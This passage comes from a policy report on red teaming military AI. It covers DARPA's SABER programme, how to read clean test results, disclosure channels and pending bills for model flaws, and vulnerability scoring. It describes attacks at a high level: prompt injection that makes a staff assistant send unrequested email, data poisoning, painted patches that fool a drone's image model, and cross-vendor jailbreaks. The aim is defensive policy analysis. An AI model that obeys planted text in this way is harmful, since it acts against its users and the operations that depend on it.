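*R* = 1 / (θ*ₚP* + θ*ₜT* + θ*꜀C*).

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The three θ values are the weights of these factors and add up to 1. The goal is to raise *R* above its baseline by 10%, 20% and then 40% over the later experiments.

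Suppose an attack halves a vehicle's speed, so that *P* = 0.5, with *T* = 0.4 and *C* = 0.3. If the three factors count equally, the denominator is their average, 0.4, and *R* is 2.5. If the team then halves the time and cost without slowing the vehicle further, *R* rises to about 3.5, which meets the 40% goal. Faster and cheaper attacks make a system riskier to use, but a commander also needs to see the three numbers separately. Bastian's slides call 1/*R* a proxy for operational security risk, which is confusing because 1/*R* falls as attacks become more damaging.

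BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract in early February 2026, and Lockheed Martin won a $4.7 million contract later that month (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. Kitware leads the work on physical attacks, with Scientific Systems Company as its partner, and will take part in field tests.

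If the programme's schedule started in February, the ground-vehicle exercise began in June, and three of its four experiments were due by the end of November. Kitware's later announcement suggests that the programme may be behind that schedule. DARPA may publish few of the results, because much of the work is secret and contractors need the agency's approval to publish anything.

The ground vehicle may come from RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving. A prospective bidder assumed so in a question, and DARPA did not correct the assumption. In mid-October 2026, four RACER vehicles searched for simulated enemies at Fort Knox, with a human approving every shot, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. The testers considered the vehicles ready for deployment. The article does not mention any attacks on the vehicles' AI, so units could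 receive such vehicles before learning what SABER found.

### Crowdsourced pilots and an allied trial

DoD has also asked large groups of people to look for flaws in language models. In early 2024, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office offered rewards to members of the public for finding bias in chatbots. It later ran a medical pilot with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and announced the results in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

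People who know the work can spot a dangerous error that a security specialist would miss, such as a summary that leaves out an allergy. But 800 findings do not give a failure rate without the number of attempts, and clinicians typing questions do not show how a foreign intelligence service would attack the system. In a test of the staff assistant, logistics officers could judge which errors would harm a real operation, while a trained red team planted the malicious emails.

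Britain, the United States and Australia held an earlier field trial, TORVICE, in South Australia in late 2023. They tested a network of British and American robotic ground vehicles, some of which stood in for missile launchers. Australian scientists simulated electronic warfare, optical attacks and interference with navigation, according to Cooper (2024), in *DOD, International Partners Test Robotic Vehicles & Sensors in Joint Trial*. A DoD official said the exercise included rigorous red teaming of the AI.

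Bastian's 2025 statement that operational AI red teaming did not exist therefore seems a little too strong. But Cooper gives no success rates, and a vehicle that loses its navigation signal may stop even if its AI component has no flaw. SABER requires attacks that affect the AI, which should make its results easier to interpret.

### Should cyber red teams do this work?

Sinha and colleagues, several of whom work at the Software Engineering Institute, a DoD-funded research centre, think AI red teaming should become a specialised form of cyber red teaming. They cite a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber teams attacked an AI component, and no AI team reported agreeing terms beforehand, scanning the system or exploiting its ordinary software. Real attackers take the easiest route, so either kind of team alone would miss some likely attacks.

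Military red teams seldom publish their work, so the review may not reflect military practice, but the rest of the argument does not depend on the review. Cyber teams already have rules of engagement, ways of imitating particular enemies and well-maintained tools, whereas many AI attack tools are poorly maintained research code. Cyber teams also have experience with flaws that nobody can fully patch, such as Spectre, a weakness in modern processors. For these, the industry blocks known attacks where it can and adds other layers of protection.

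Opponents reply that AI is fundamentally different from software, and that cybersecurity practices could impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. Majumdar and colleagues raise another objection, that current AI red teaming focuses mainly on models and neglects the people, procedures and organisations around them. They would start red teaming before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the task needs AI at all, and continue until the system is retired. In their account, red teaming began as a Prussian war game, and the US Army later developed it into a way of challenging the assumptions behind a plan.

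For the drone, such a team might ask whether a tired crew switches off the thermal camera because it gives too many alarms, or whether a junior operator dares to overrule a label. A cyber team that looked only for ways into the computers would miss both problems, but it could look for them too if the rules of engagement allowed it. Majumdar and colleagues also want to borrow from cybersecurity, though they caution that its methods may not transfer fully to systems that behave unpredictably.

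A team of both cyber and AI specialists looks like the best choice for a programme office. *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes government-led red teams for AI companies, says that cyber teams typically lack machine-learning expertise, while AI specialists may not know how state hackers operate. The team also needs someone who has operated the system on real missions. Even this team won't be able to test for some flaws. For example, *AI Integrity* says it is unclear how to red-team the poisoning of pretraining data.

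### How much a clean result shows

The formula used for camouflage patches, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), gives the upper limit on the success rate after *n* independent failures. When *n* is large, this limit is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Thirty trials without a success support a claim of "below 10%", 60 support "below 5%" and 300 support "below 1%". One success in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

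Field tests rarely include that many trials. A week-long experiment with ten missions a day gives 70 trials, and if every attack fails, the limit is still 4.3%. The claim also covers only the attacks and conditions that the team tried. Three hundred failed attacks with one painted panel on clear days don't show how often an attack would succeed in fog or with a better panel. An enemy who can choose the conditions will pick the worst ones for the system, so the limit for each condition matters. If the team splits 300 trials equally among ten conditions, each gets only 30, and its limit is about 10% even if every attack fails.

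A good red team also changes its attack after each failure, so its attempts are not repeated trials of the same attack. If all of them fail, the office has learned that a team of a certain size, with certain access, found no way through in the time it had. That is useful evidence, but the office can't convert it into a percentage. The report should state the team's size, skills, access and time so readers can judge how a stronger opponent might do.

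### Who is left to do it

Programme offices have an interest in their systems passing, so Congress created an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee realistic testing. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), Congress acted because the services were not testing weapons adequately and it was not getting the information it needed. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* reports that the Director's office is also one of SABER's government partners.

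In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It had 94 people at the time, 82 of them civilians, according to DefenseScoop. Hegseth wrote in a memo that redundant and non-essential functions were slowing the delivery of the best weapons to troops, Military Times (2025) reported. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

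Former senior defence officials accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding but warned of losing independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Warren predicted that the decision would cost lives and waste money.

GAO concluded in June 2026 that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the testing of 173 weapon programmes. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office went from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, then recovered to 45, while its list of programmes fell from 265 to 173. That is about two programmes per post before the cuts and nearly four now. GAO also found gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which the office would need to judge the kind of combined attack that SABER is studying.

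These findings support the critics' argument about capacity. It is less clear whether a larger office would have caught more flaws in AI, because Bastian's account implies that DoD had no established way of looking for them even before the cuts. Other parts of DoD are also short of people and coordination. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the council through which DoD organisations share advice on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

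The test office has also limited outsiders' access to its annual reports by moving them behind a DoD login, including some that had been public for years. A DoD official said foreign adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Critics suspect an attempt to avoid scrutiny, and the law requires the office to publish the reports. The official's concern is reasonable for new findings, but removing old reports achieves little because any serious adversary has had years to download them.

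## Reporting a flaw and deciding who may know of it

When a red team finds a flaw, the programme office has to tell the people who can fix it, but each person it tells could leak it. Ordinary software has long-standing rules for this, but they don't fit flaws in models well. Members of Congress spent much of 2026 proposing new rules, none of which had become law by 5 December.

### The existing channels

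Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the product's maker first and publishes once the flaw is fixed or an agreed time has passed. The delay lets customers install a patch before attackers can read about the flaw, and the deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the report. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists.

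DoD has run its own disclosure programme since November 2016. Anyone may look for flaws in its public-facing systems and report them to the DoD Cyber Crime Center, and DoD promises not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. A voluntary version covers contractors. In a one-year pilot that ended in 2022, researchers sent in 1,015 reports about 41 companies, and 401 of the reports needed action. DoD made the contractor version permanent in 2024.

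| Channel | What it accepts | How well it suits model flaws |
|---|---|---|
| DoD's programme | Flaws in public-facing DoD systems | Outsiders can reach few military models |
| DoD's version for contractors | Flaws in public-facing systems of companies that join | Same problem |
| Suppliers' programmes | Flaws in the supplier's own products | Depends on the supplier and the type of flaw |
| CERT/CC | Flaws in almost any product, especially those affecting several makers | Fairly well |
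| CVE | Flaws in a named product | Well for faults in the surrounding software, badly for the model itself |
| CISA's list of exploited flaws | Flaws with a CVE number, evidence of use and a clear remedy | Badly, because many have no clear remedy |

Outsiders can't log in to the staff assistant or connect to the drone, so DoD's two programmes will rarely receive reports about either. But they can test the public version of the assistant's model and report any flaws to the supplier. Google, whose Gemini is on DoD's portal, opened a reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. It covered planted text that makes a product leak data or take an unauthorised action, but Google asked people to report jailbreaks through its products' feedback tools instead.

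### Flaws without a faulty version or a fix

EchoLeak got a CVE number because Microsoft could repair faults in one product, but prompt injection in general has no faulty version to list.

The same attack may work on models from several companies, which leaves it unclear who should request an identifying number for the flaw. There is also no agreed threshold for what counts as a flaw. If an attack using planted text succeeds once in 200 tries, suppliers might disagree about whether that is a vulnerability or normal behavior.

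CERT/CC has published notices about such flaws anyway. In March 2020, it warned that attackers could make classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method, give almost any wrong answer. The notice applied to most modern image models, including any that a drone might carry, and CERT/CC could only recommend precautions such as adversarial testing. In April 2025, it described two jailbreaks that worked on services from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. Such a notice can reach many suppliers at once, unlike a report to one company. But a programme office that receives it still has to find out how often the attack succeeds on its own system.

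Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unpatchable weakness as a class and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability. Security teams already make a similar distinction between types of weakness, catalogued in CWE, and individual vulnerabilities, catalogued in CVE. CWE has had an entry for prompt injection since 2024. A catalogue of attack wordings would never be complete. Numbering the routes by which an injection does harm, such as a chat window that loads external images, would probably be more useful, because a supplier can close a route and a customer can check that it is closed.

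Sinha and colleagues also expect disclosure to take longer and involve more organisations when no patch exists, especially for open models, whose makers cannot recall copies already downloaded. But a longer delay leaves other users exposed if an attacker finds the flaw independently.

In 2025, a group led by Shayne Longpre proposed standard flaw reports, legal protection for outside testers, and a centre that would pass on reports of flaws affecting several suppliers' general-purpose models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), a bill introduced on 18 June, takes up part of this idea. It would have NIST set up a voluntary reporting programme. According to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, NIST would consult CISA and support common definitions and a national database.

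Sinha and colleagues, who want to merge cyber and AI red teams, also oppose separate disclosure centres for AI. EchoLeak supports their view because it combined a model flaw with ordinary software flaws, and two centres might each have received only part of the problem. A shared database that existing centres can use avoids this if suppliers contribute to it.

### Section 1501 of the House defence bill

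Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create one reporting programme for all of DoD. In the text that the committee's cyber subcommittee released in May 2026, a "covered AI incident" is an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits
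- materially degrades performance or reliability in real use or a realistic test
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm

A "covered AI vulnerability" is an exploitable weakness or systemic issue that could materially affect the mission, compromise the system's integrity, create a safety risk or lead to unauthorised or unintended behaviour. Under these definitions, an incident could include the drone missing a column of trucks because of snow in a realistic trial, even though no enemy was involved. The vulnerability definition covers practically every language model in use, since all of them are open to prompt injection. Unless DoD explains what counts as new, an office could file a report as soon as it installs the staff assistant.

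The Secretary would have to require "prompt" reporting to an official he designates, with no fixed deadline. The official would then decide whether each case needs a department-wide, programme-level or local response. The text gives no criteria for choosing.

| Level | What must follow |
|---|---|
| Department-wide | A coordinated response, a written corrective action plan, and a check that its mitigations are in place before operational use continues |
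| Programme | Whatever response the Secretary considers appropriate, such as retesting or limits on use |
| Local | Nothing further that the section specifies |

Even the strictest rule only requires the official to confirm that the measures in the plan exist, and doesn't require anyone to test whether they work. It also refers to the mitigations "if any", so a plan might contain none. If only one fleet uses the drone's image model, a flaw in that model would probably count as a programme matter, and neither the plan nor the check would be compulsory.

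Other parts of the section are more useful to investigators. DoD would need a way to get timely access to logs and model information, and would have to send Congress yearly counts of reports, with trends and corrective actions, from 2027 to 2031. Another section of the bill calls for a register of the versions and security status of models on DoD's main AI platforms. When a report arrives, investigators could use that register to find other offices that use the same model.

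### Broad definitions and limited protection

In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, the law firm Wiley (2026) calls the definitions "incredibly broad" and notes that they cover harms the bill does not define. Wiley also finds it unclear who would have to report. It warns that contractors may hesitate to show DoD unfinished models if every weakness might have to be reported. The firm advises contractors, so it has reason to stress the burdens on them, but the concern is reasonable because early models are expected to have flaws and DoD benefits from seeing those flaws before it buys.

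A broad definition of incidents makes sense, because a rule covering only attacks would require an operator to find out why a label was missing before she reported it. The case for a broad definition of vulnerabilities is weaker. A Senate bill that the Office of Senator Warner (2026) published in July limits the term to weaknesses that a third party could exploit to subvert an AI system without authorisation. DoD could accept reports of almost any incident but ask for vulnerability reports only when someone has found a new attack or a much higher success rate.

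Section 1501 would protect service members, civilian staff and contractors at any tier who report in good faith. Wiley objects that the section rules out punishment only "on the basis of that report alone". If a contractor reports a serious flaw, DoD could still end the contract because of the flaw itself. It's hard to see how the law could forbid that, since DoD must be able to stop buying a dangerous product. But companies may well stay quiet about flaws because they could lose the contract.

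The text also bars retaliation only by DoD, so an engineer at the drone maker who reported a flaw in her own company's model would get no protection under this section if the company fired her. Existing law protects contractors' employees who report certain problems, such as a substantial danger to public safety, but a model flaw might not qualify. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by protecting current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who disclose security vulnerabilities. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

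### Reporting duties for large suppliers

Two Senate bills deal with what suppliers must tell DoD. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the first, S. 4656, on 2 June 2026. This bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would require suppliers of models that the Secretary designates as "frontier" to report within 72 hours any theft of model weights, foreign attempts to gain access, supply-chain compromises and poisoned data. They would have seven days to report a material vulnerability, a backdoor or newly discovered dangerous behaviour.

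Each report would go to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. DoD would then pass it to several offices, including the one that manages the contract, the NSA's AI security centre and Cyber Command. It would also notify the armed services committees within seven days of receiving the report. DoD would have to publish examples of what counts as reportable, which would address the most likely source of disputes. The bill would also restrict some military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons, which could make it harder to pass.

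Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks then introduced a narrower bill, S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to companies that have or seek DoD AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. A small drone maker would not be covered, but the developers of the staff assistant's model probably would be, because DoD's 2025 contracts with four AI companies were worth up to $200 million each.

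These companies would have to describe their security measures, say who has access to their model weights and report suspected material incidents. At least once every 90 days, they would have to certify that the information was still accurate and complete. Vincent reports that they would have 72 hours to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, and seven days from learning that a vulnerability or worrying behaviour was material to report it. The Vanguard USA also gives the 72-hour deadline but mentions seven days only as the Secretary's deadline for informing Congress. S. 4656 sets seven-day deadlines for both the companies and the Secretary.

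A supplier could delay the start of the seven days by deciding slowly whether a flaw is material. A programme office could reduce this problem by specifying in its own contract that the seven days start when the supplier first reproduces an attack.

### Where the proposals stood in early December 2026

The House passed its version of the defence bill in July. *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (The Legal 500, 2026) reports that the Senate's version stalled because Democrats objected to its spending level and to the war with Iran, but that staff from both chambers began negotiating a compromise in September. On 3 December, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step towards a package that could include the defence bill, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). *Shutdown talks pick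 up as Democrats press to limit military action* (The Business Times) describes the bill's inclusion as still under discussion. Section 1501 was therefore not law, and the negotiators could change or drop it.

S. 4656 and S. 5601 had gone to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and H.R. 9333 to the House science committee. Each will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors can reintroduce it. Parts of the bills could also become law through the defence bill. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks describes work on defence-bill language that would make government AI contractors report possible insider threats.

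President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 is in force but relies on voluntary cooperation. It tells agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order also provides for a clearinghouse. How useful the clearinghouse is to a programme office will depend on whether it handles flaws in the models themselves or only software flaws that AI tools find.

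### Telling the supplier, warning allies, publishing or keeping quiet

Unlike a private researcher, a government that finds a flaw can keep it secret and use it against an adversary. US agencies weigh this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the White House's November 2017 charter, an agency submits flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. Other agencies have five working days to declare an interest. A board with members from DoD, the intelligence agencies and civilian departments such as Commerce and Treasury then weighs the options.

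The board considers how many people use the product and how badly an attacker could hurt them, what the flaw is worth for intelligence or military operations, and how relations with companies and allies would suffer if the secret came out. If it decides to keep the flaw secret, it must reconsider at least once a year. It can also limit disclosure, for example by warning allies through classified channels or distributing a mitigation without describing the flaw. In fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process, including ten that it had considered in earlier years. It does not publish how many it keeps secret. Britain's GCHQ published a similar process in 2018, in which disclosure is the default.

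The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released a stolen tool for exploiting the flaw, and in May the WannaCry attack used that tool to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Many victims had not installed the patch, and for a comparable flaw in a model, a patch might not exist.

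The US process may not cover model flaws. Its charter excludes the misuse of a product's existing features and the discovery that a product has no built-in security. Someone who wanted to keep a prompt injection technique secret could argue that it only misuses the model's ability to follow instructions. The White House could settle this by stating that a repeatable attack on a widely used model counts as a vulnerability.

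The process may also become more important as the government gets access to more unreleased models. The American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced in November, would require developers to give the NSA access to models before release, MeriTalk reports. The NSA both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, so it could find flaws that it has reasons both to report and to keep secret.

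Warning allies is often the easiest choice to defend. NATO has its own version of Maven, so a flaw in a model that both versions use would probably expose NATO too. Yet S. 4656 names only American recipients for suppliers' reports, and section 1501 does not mention allies. A programme office should find out in advance which allies use the same model and decide who may contact them.

Publishing helps the many users who would never receive a private warning, but it also gives attackers a method that may keep working. The publisher can reduce that risk by describing the class of attack, its measured success rate and the best mitigations, but leaving out the exact text that works. Publishing a flaw in the drone's own image model has little benefit because nobody else uses the model, and it would show the enemy what to paint on its trucks to fool it. Publishing would help other users if the contractor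 started from a public model and the flaw came with it.

### When both sides use the same model

In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a chatbot on an early version of Llama, Meta's open model. Within days, Meta announced that it was opening Llama to US national security agencies. If a flaw affects a model that both militaries use, DoD can't keep the flaw secret for use in attacks without leaving its own users exposed.

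A simple comparison helps to show when secrecy could still make sense. Let *b* be the value of using the flaw against an enemy, *h* the harm if the enemy uses it against DoD, and *q* the chance that the enemy finds it while DoD keeps quiet. Telling the supplier leads to a mitigation that removes a share *m* of the harm at home and a share *k* of the value abroad. Secrecy is worthwhile only if

*k* × *b* > *q* × *m* × *h*.

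If both sides use the same hosted service, one mitigation protects both, so *k* and *m* are about equal and secrecy is better if *b* is greater than *q* × *h*. With an open model, DoD can install improved weights while the enemy may keep running an old copy, which makes *k* smaller than *m*. If *b* and *h* are equal and *q* is 0.3, secrecy is better for the hosted service. For an open model with *k* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.8, the two sides of the comparison are 0.2 and 0.24, so disclosure is slightly better. These numbers are invented, and nobody could measure *b* or *h* precisely.

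The chance that outsiders will find a flaw matters a great deal in deciding whether to keep it secret. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret software flaws each year. At that rate, a secret has about a 94% chance of lasting a year. If the rate were 10% a month, the chance would be only 28%. No one has published a comparable figure for language models, but outsiders probably rediscover their flaws faster. Thousands of people try to break popular models, automated attackers search for new prompt injections, and Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across several model families.

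The best argument for secrecy is that DoD can protect itself without disclosing the flaw. It could remove the staff assistant's mail tool or retrain its own copy of an open model. Either step would lower *h* and leave the enemy vulnerable. But defence contractors, allies and hospitals use the same commercial models and would stay unprotected. An unexplained order to switch off a tool also hints to observant people that a flaw exists, and attacks on a hosted model leave traces in the supplier's logs.

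Telling the supplier about a flaw can inform an adversary. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within two days of learning about them. If those rules apply to an open model from a Chinese company, a report to its developer could reach the Chinese government well before any fix. In that case, DoD might warn its own users and allies before telling the developer.

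The case for telling the supplier promptly is strong when a commercial model has many American users. Secrecy is easier to justify when only the enemy uses the model. For example, a pattern that blinds an enemy's custom drone model puts no DoD system at risk unless DoD's drones share the weakness. Testers can check for that before anyone decides whether to keep the flaw secret.

### One flaw from discovery to publication

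Suppose an outside researcher finds that certain planted text makes the public version of the staff assistant's model send email the user never asked for. He reports it to the supplier on Monday 2 November 2026, and the supplier reproduces the attack on 4 November and judges it material. The table shows what would happen next under the current rules and under the main proposals.

| Date | Step | Status |
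|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Researcher tells the supplier, and CERT/CC if other companies' models may be affected | Voluntary |
| Date set in the contract | Supplier tells DoD, if the flaw is critical or attackers are using it | In force through DoD's instruction, if the contract has the required term |
| 7 November | 72-hour deadline, if the supplier also discovered on 4 November that someone had stolen weights or poisoned data | Proposed in S. 4656 |
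| 11 November | Seven-day deadline for a material vulnerability | Proposed in S. 4656 and, by Vincent's account, S. 5601 |
| 18 November | DoD's deadline to notify Congress, if the supplier reported on 11 November | Proposed in S. 4656 |
| "Promptly", with no date | DoD office reports to the designated official, who chooses a level of response | Proposed in section 1501 |
| 17 December | CERT/CC publishes, if it received the report on 2 November | CERT/CC's normal policy |

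Only one of these steps legally requires anyone to tell DoD, and it applies only to "critical" flaws. If the supplier rated the flaw as moderate, the programme office might first read about it on 17 December, six weeks after the supplier confirmed it. The separate duty to report cyber incidents would not apply, because nobody has yet attacked a DoD system.

The supplier could also request a CVE number at any point. It would be more likely to do so for a fault in the mail connector, which it can patch, than if the model just followed the planted text.

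If a DoD red team had found the flaw instead, the timing would depend on DoD. The office could tell the supplier the next day, unless the flaw went to the equities process, where agencies would have five working days just to declare an interest. The office shouldn't wait for the outcome of that process before protecting its own users. It can switch off the assistant's mail tool on the first day without telling anyone outside DoD why.

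## Ranking flaws by urgency and harm to the mission

An office may have hundreds of open security flaws and too few people to deal with them all. The scoring systems that security teams use for ordinary software help to decide which to fix first, but they suit AI models poorly and can put a flaw that hardly matters to the mission at the top of the list.

### CVSS and DoD's rules

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. A scorer answers set questions about how hard the flaw is to exploit and what harm it does, and each answer stands for a number. In version 3.1, exploitability is

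8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*.

*AV* depends on where the attacker has to be (0.85 for anywhere on a network, 0.2 for physical contact) and *AC* on how complex the attack is (0.77 for low, 0.44 for high). *PR* is 0.85 if the attacker needs no login. *UI* is 0.85 if the attack works by itself and 0.62 if a user has to do something. Impact is

6.42 × (1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)),

where *C*, *I* and *A* are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each 0.56 if high, 0.22 if low and 0 if there is none. The base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If anyone on the network can easily take over a server without logging in, exploitability is 3.9, impact is 5.9 and the score is 9.8. A different formula applies if the harm crosses a security boundary into other systems, which CVSS calls a change of scope.

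In its vulnerability management instruction, DoD (2020) tells its organisations to rank flaws by CVSS score and address the most critical first. It equates a score of 7.0 or more with a "catastrophic" effect on DoD operations, and 9.0 or more with a "cataclysmic" one. A CVSS base score cannot show the effect on operations, because it does not account for what the product is used for. DoD also calls for CVSS's environmental metrics, which adjust the score for the importance of the affected system, so offices are already permitted to rank flaws by their effect on the mission.

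### Evidence of attacks and decision trees

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, using data such as published attack code and recorded attacks. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) points out that equipment in power substations gets very low EPSS scores because criminals can't easily make money from attacking it. Military equipment probably gets low scores too, even though an enemy army has other reasons to attack it. The 30-day window is also short for a drone that may wait a year for an update. If the 30-day chance *P* stays constant, the chance over a year is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(365/30), so 3% becomes 31%.

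Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2019, leads to an action instead of a number. The user answers a few questions in a decision tree, and different kinds of organisation use different trees. In June 2026, CISA based its new patching deadlines on four questions:

- Is the flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws?
- Can untrusted people reach the system over a public network?
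- Can attackers reliably automate the attack, from reconnaissance to exploitation?
- Does the attack give total control of the software, or expose everything on the system?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 outcomes, which reduce to this:

| Publicly reachable | Automatable | Deadline if not on the list | Deadline if on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
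| No | No | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 14 days, or 3 if control is total |
| Yes | No | 60 days, or 14 if control is total | 14 days, or 3 if control is total |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days, or 3 if control is total | 3 days |

If a listed flaw gives an attacker total control and has a three-day deadline, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in. Even a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 can wait for the next major upgrade if it is unlisted, cannot be reached from outside and is hard to exploit automatically.

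### Do scorers agree?

People do not rate severity very consistently even with CVSS. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 users and retested 59 of them nine months later. Among those retested, 68% changed a severity rating. Most of the users (85%) considered CVSS inconsistent, though 80% still found it useful.

CVSS scores can vary because scorers must judge scope, which is whether the harm crosses a security boundary. An easy network attack that exposes secrets and needs no login or click scores 7.5. The same attack scores 9.3 if the scorer decides that the harm crosses a security boundary and that the attack also alters a little data. EchoLeak received both scores.

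Different systems agree even less. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.00 for CVSS and EPSS, and ranged from −0.01 to 0.00 for CVSS and SSVC. According to Hellsten and colleagues, the study covered 600 Microsoft flaws, and only five were in the top 100 of all four systems it compared. Low agreement between systems is partly to be expected, because severity and the likelihood of an attack are different things. The same person can also give the same flaw a different severity nine months later, which is more worrying.

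The choice of ranking system can change how urgently an office treats a flaw. Hellsten and colleagues applied several systems to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. SSVC put 621 of 659 records in its least urgent category and only two in its most urgent. Yet the 113 flaws with full CVSS data had an average score of 7.55, which DoD would class as high.

### Where models don't fit

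An attack on a model succeeds with some probability, but CVSS has only two levels of attack complexity. An injection that works once in three tries and one that works once in 3,000 could easily get the same score. CISA's decision tree handles this slightly better, since CERT/CC counts a very low chance of total control as partial control. But the tree also requires judging whether an attack can be reliably automated, which is hard when an attacker can reliably send 10,000 emails but each one will probably fail.

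Conditions also matter, since a patch on a truck may work in daylight at 30 metres and fail at dusk or at 60. CVSS's base score doesn't account for these conditions, and it is unclear how to classify the attacker's location. The patch gets 4.2 if a scorer treats it as a physical attack of high complexity that badly damages integrity, but 5.9 if the scorer picks "network" as the closest alternative because nobody touched the drone.

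The same model can also be used in systems of very unequal importance, but a flaw in it has the same base score whether the model sorts leave requests or marks vehicles for attack. DoD's network defenders already take the mission into account. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations* (2026), Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads the agency that runs DoD's networks, described a "mission thread defense" that gives priority to the systems commanders depend on for their decisions. A programme office can rank its flaws the same way.

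Researchers who score model flaws get results that are hard to use. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) rated 56 attacks on language models with four systems, including CVSS and SSVC, and found that the scores barely differed between attacks. However, three language models did the scoring, with human checks, so the study doesn't show how experts would have rated the attacks. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated six threats critical under a method from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, but none under CVSS. In *SkillVetBench* (2026), which examined add-on skills for agents, prompt injection flaws had an average CVSS score of only 3.57. When an AI threat has no matching CVE, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) uses values from ordinary flaws that look similar. That is reasonable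 for a connector that leaks data, but not for a truck painted to fool a model, because no ordinary CVE is similar enough.

### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP has also designed a score for AI agents, called AIVSS. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). The formula is

(*B* + (10 − *B*) × (*F*/10) × *T*) × *M*.

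*B* is the base score from CVSS version 4.0, so the version 3.1 scores that DoD uses can't be substituted. *F* is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and memory between sessions, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working method of attack exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* ranges from 1 for weak or no defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

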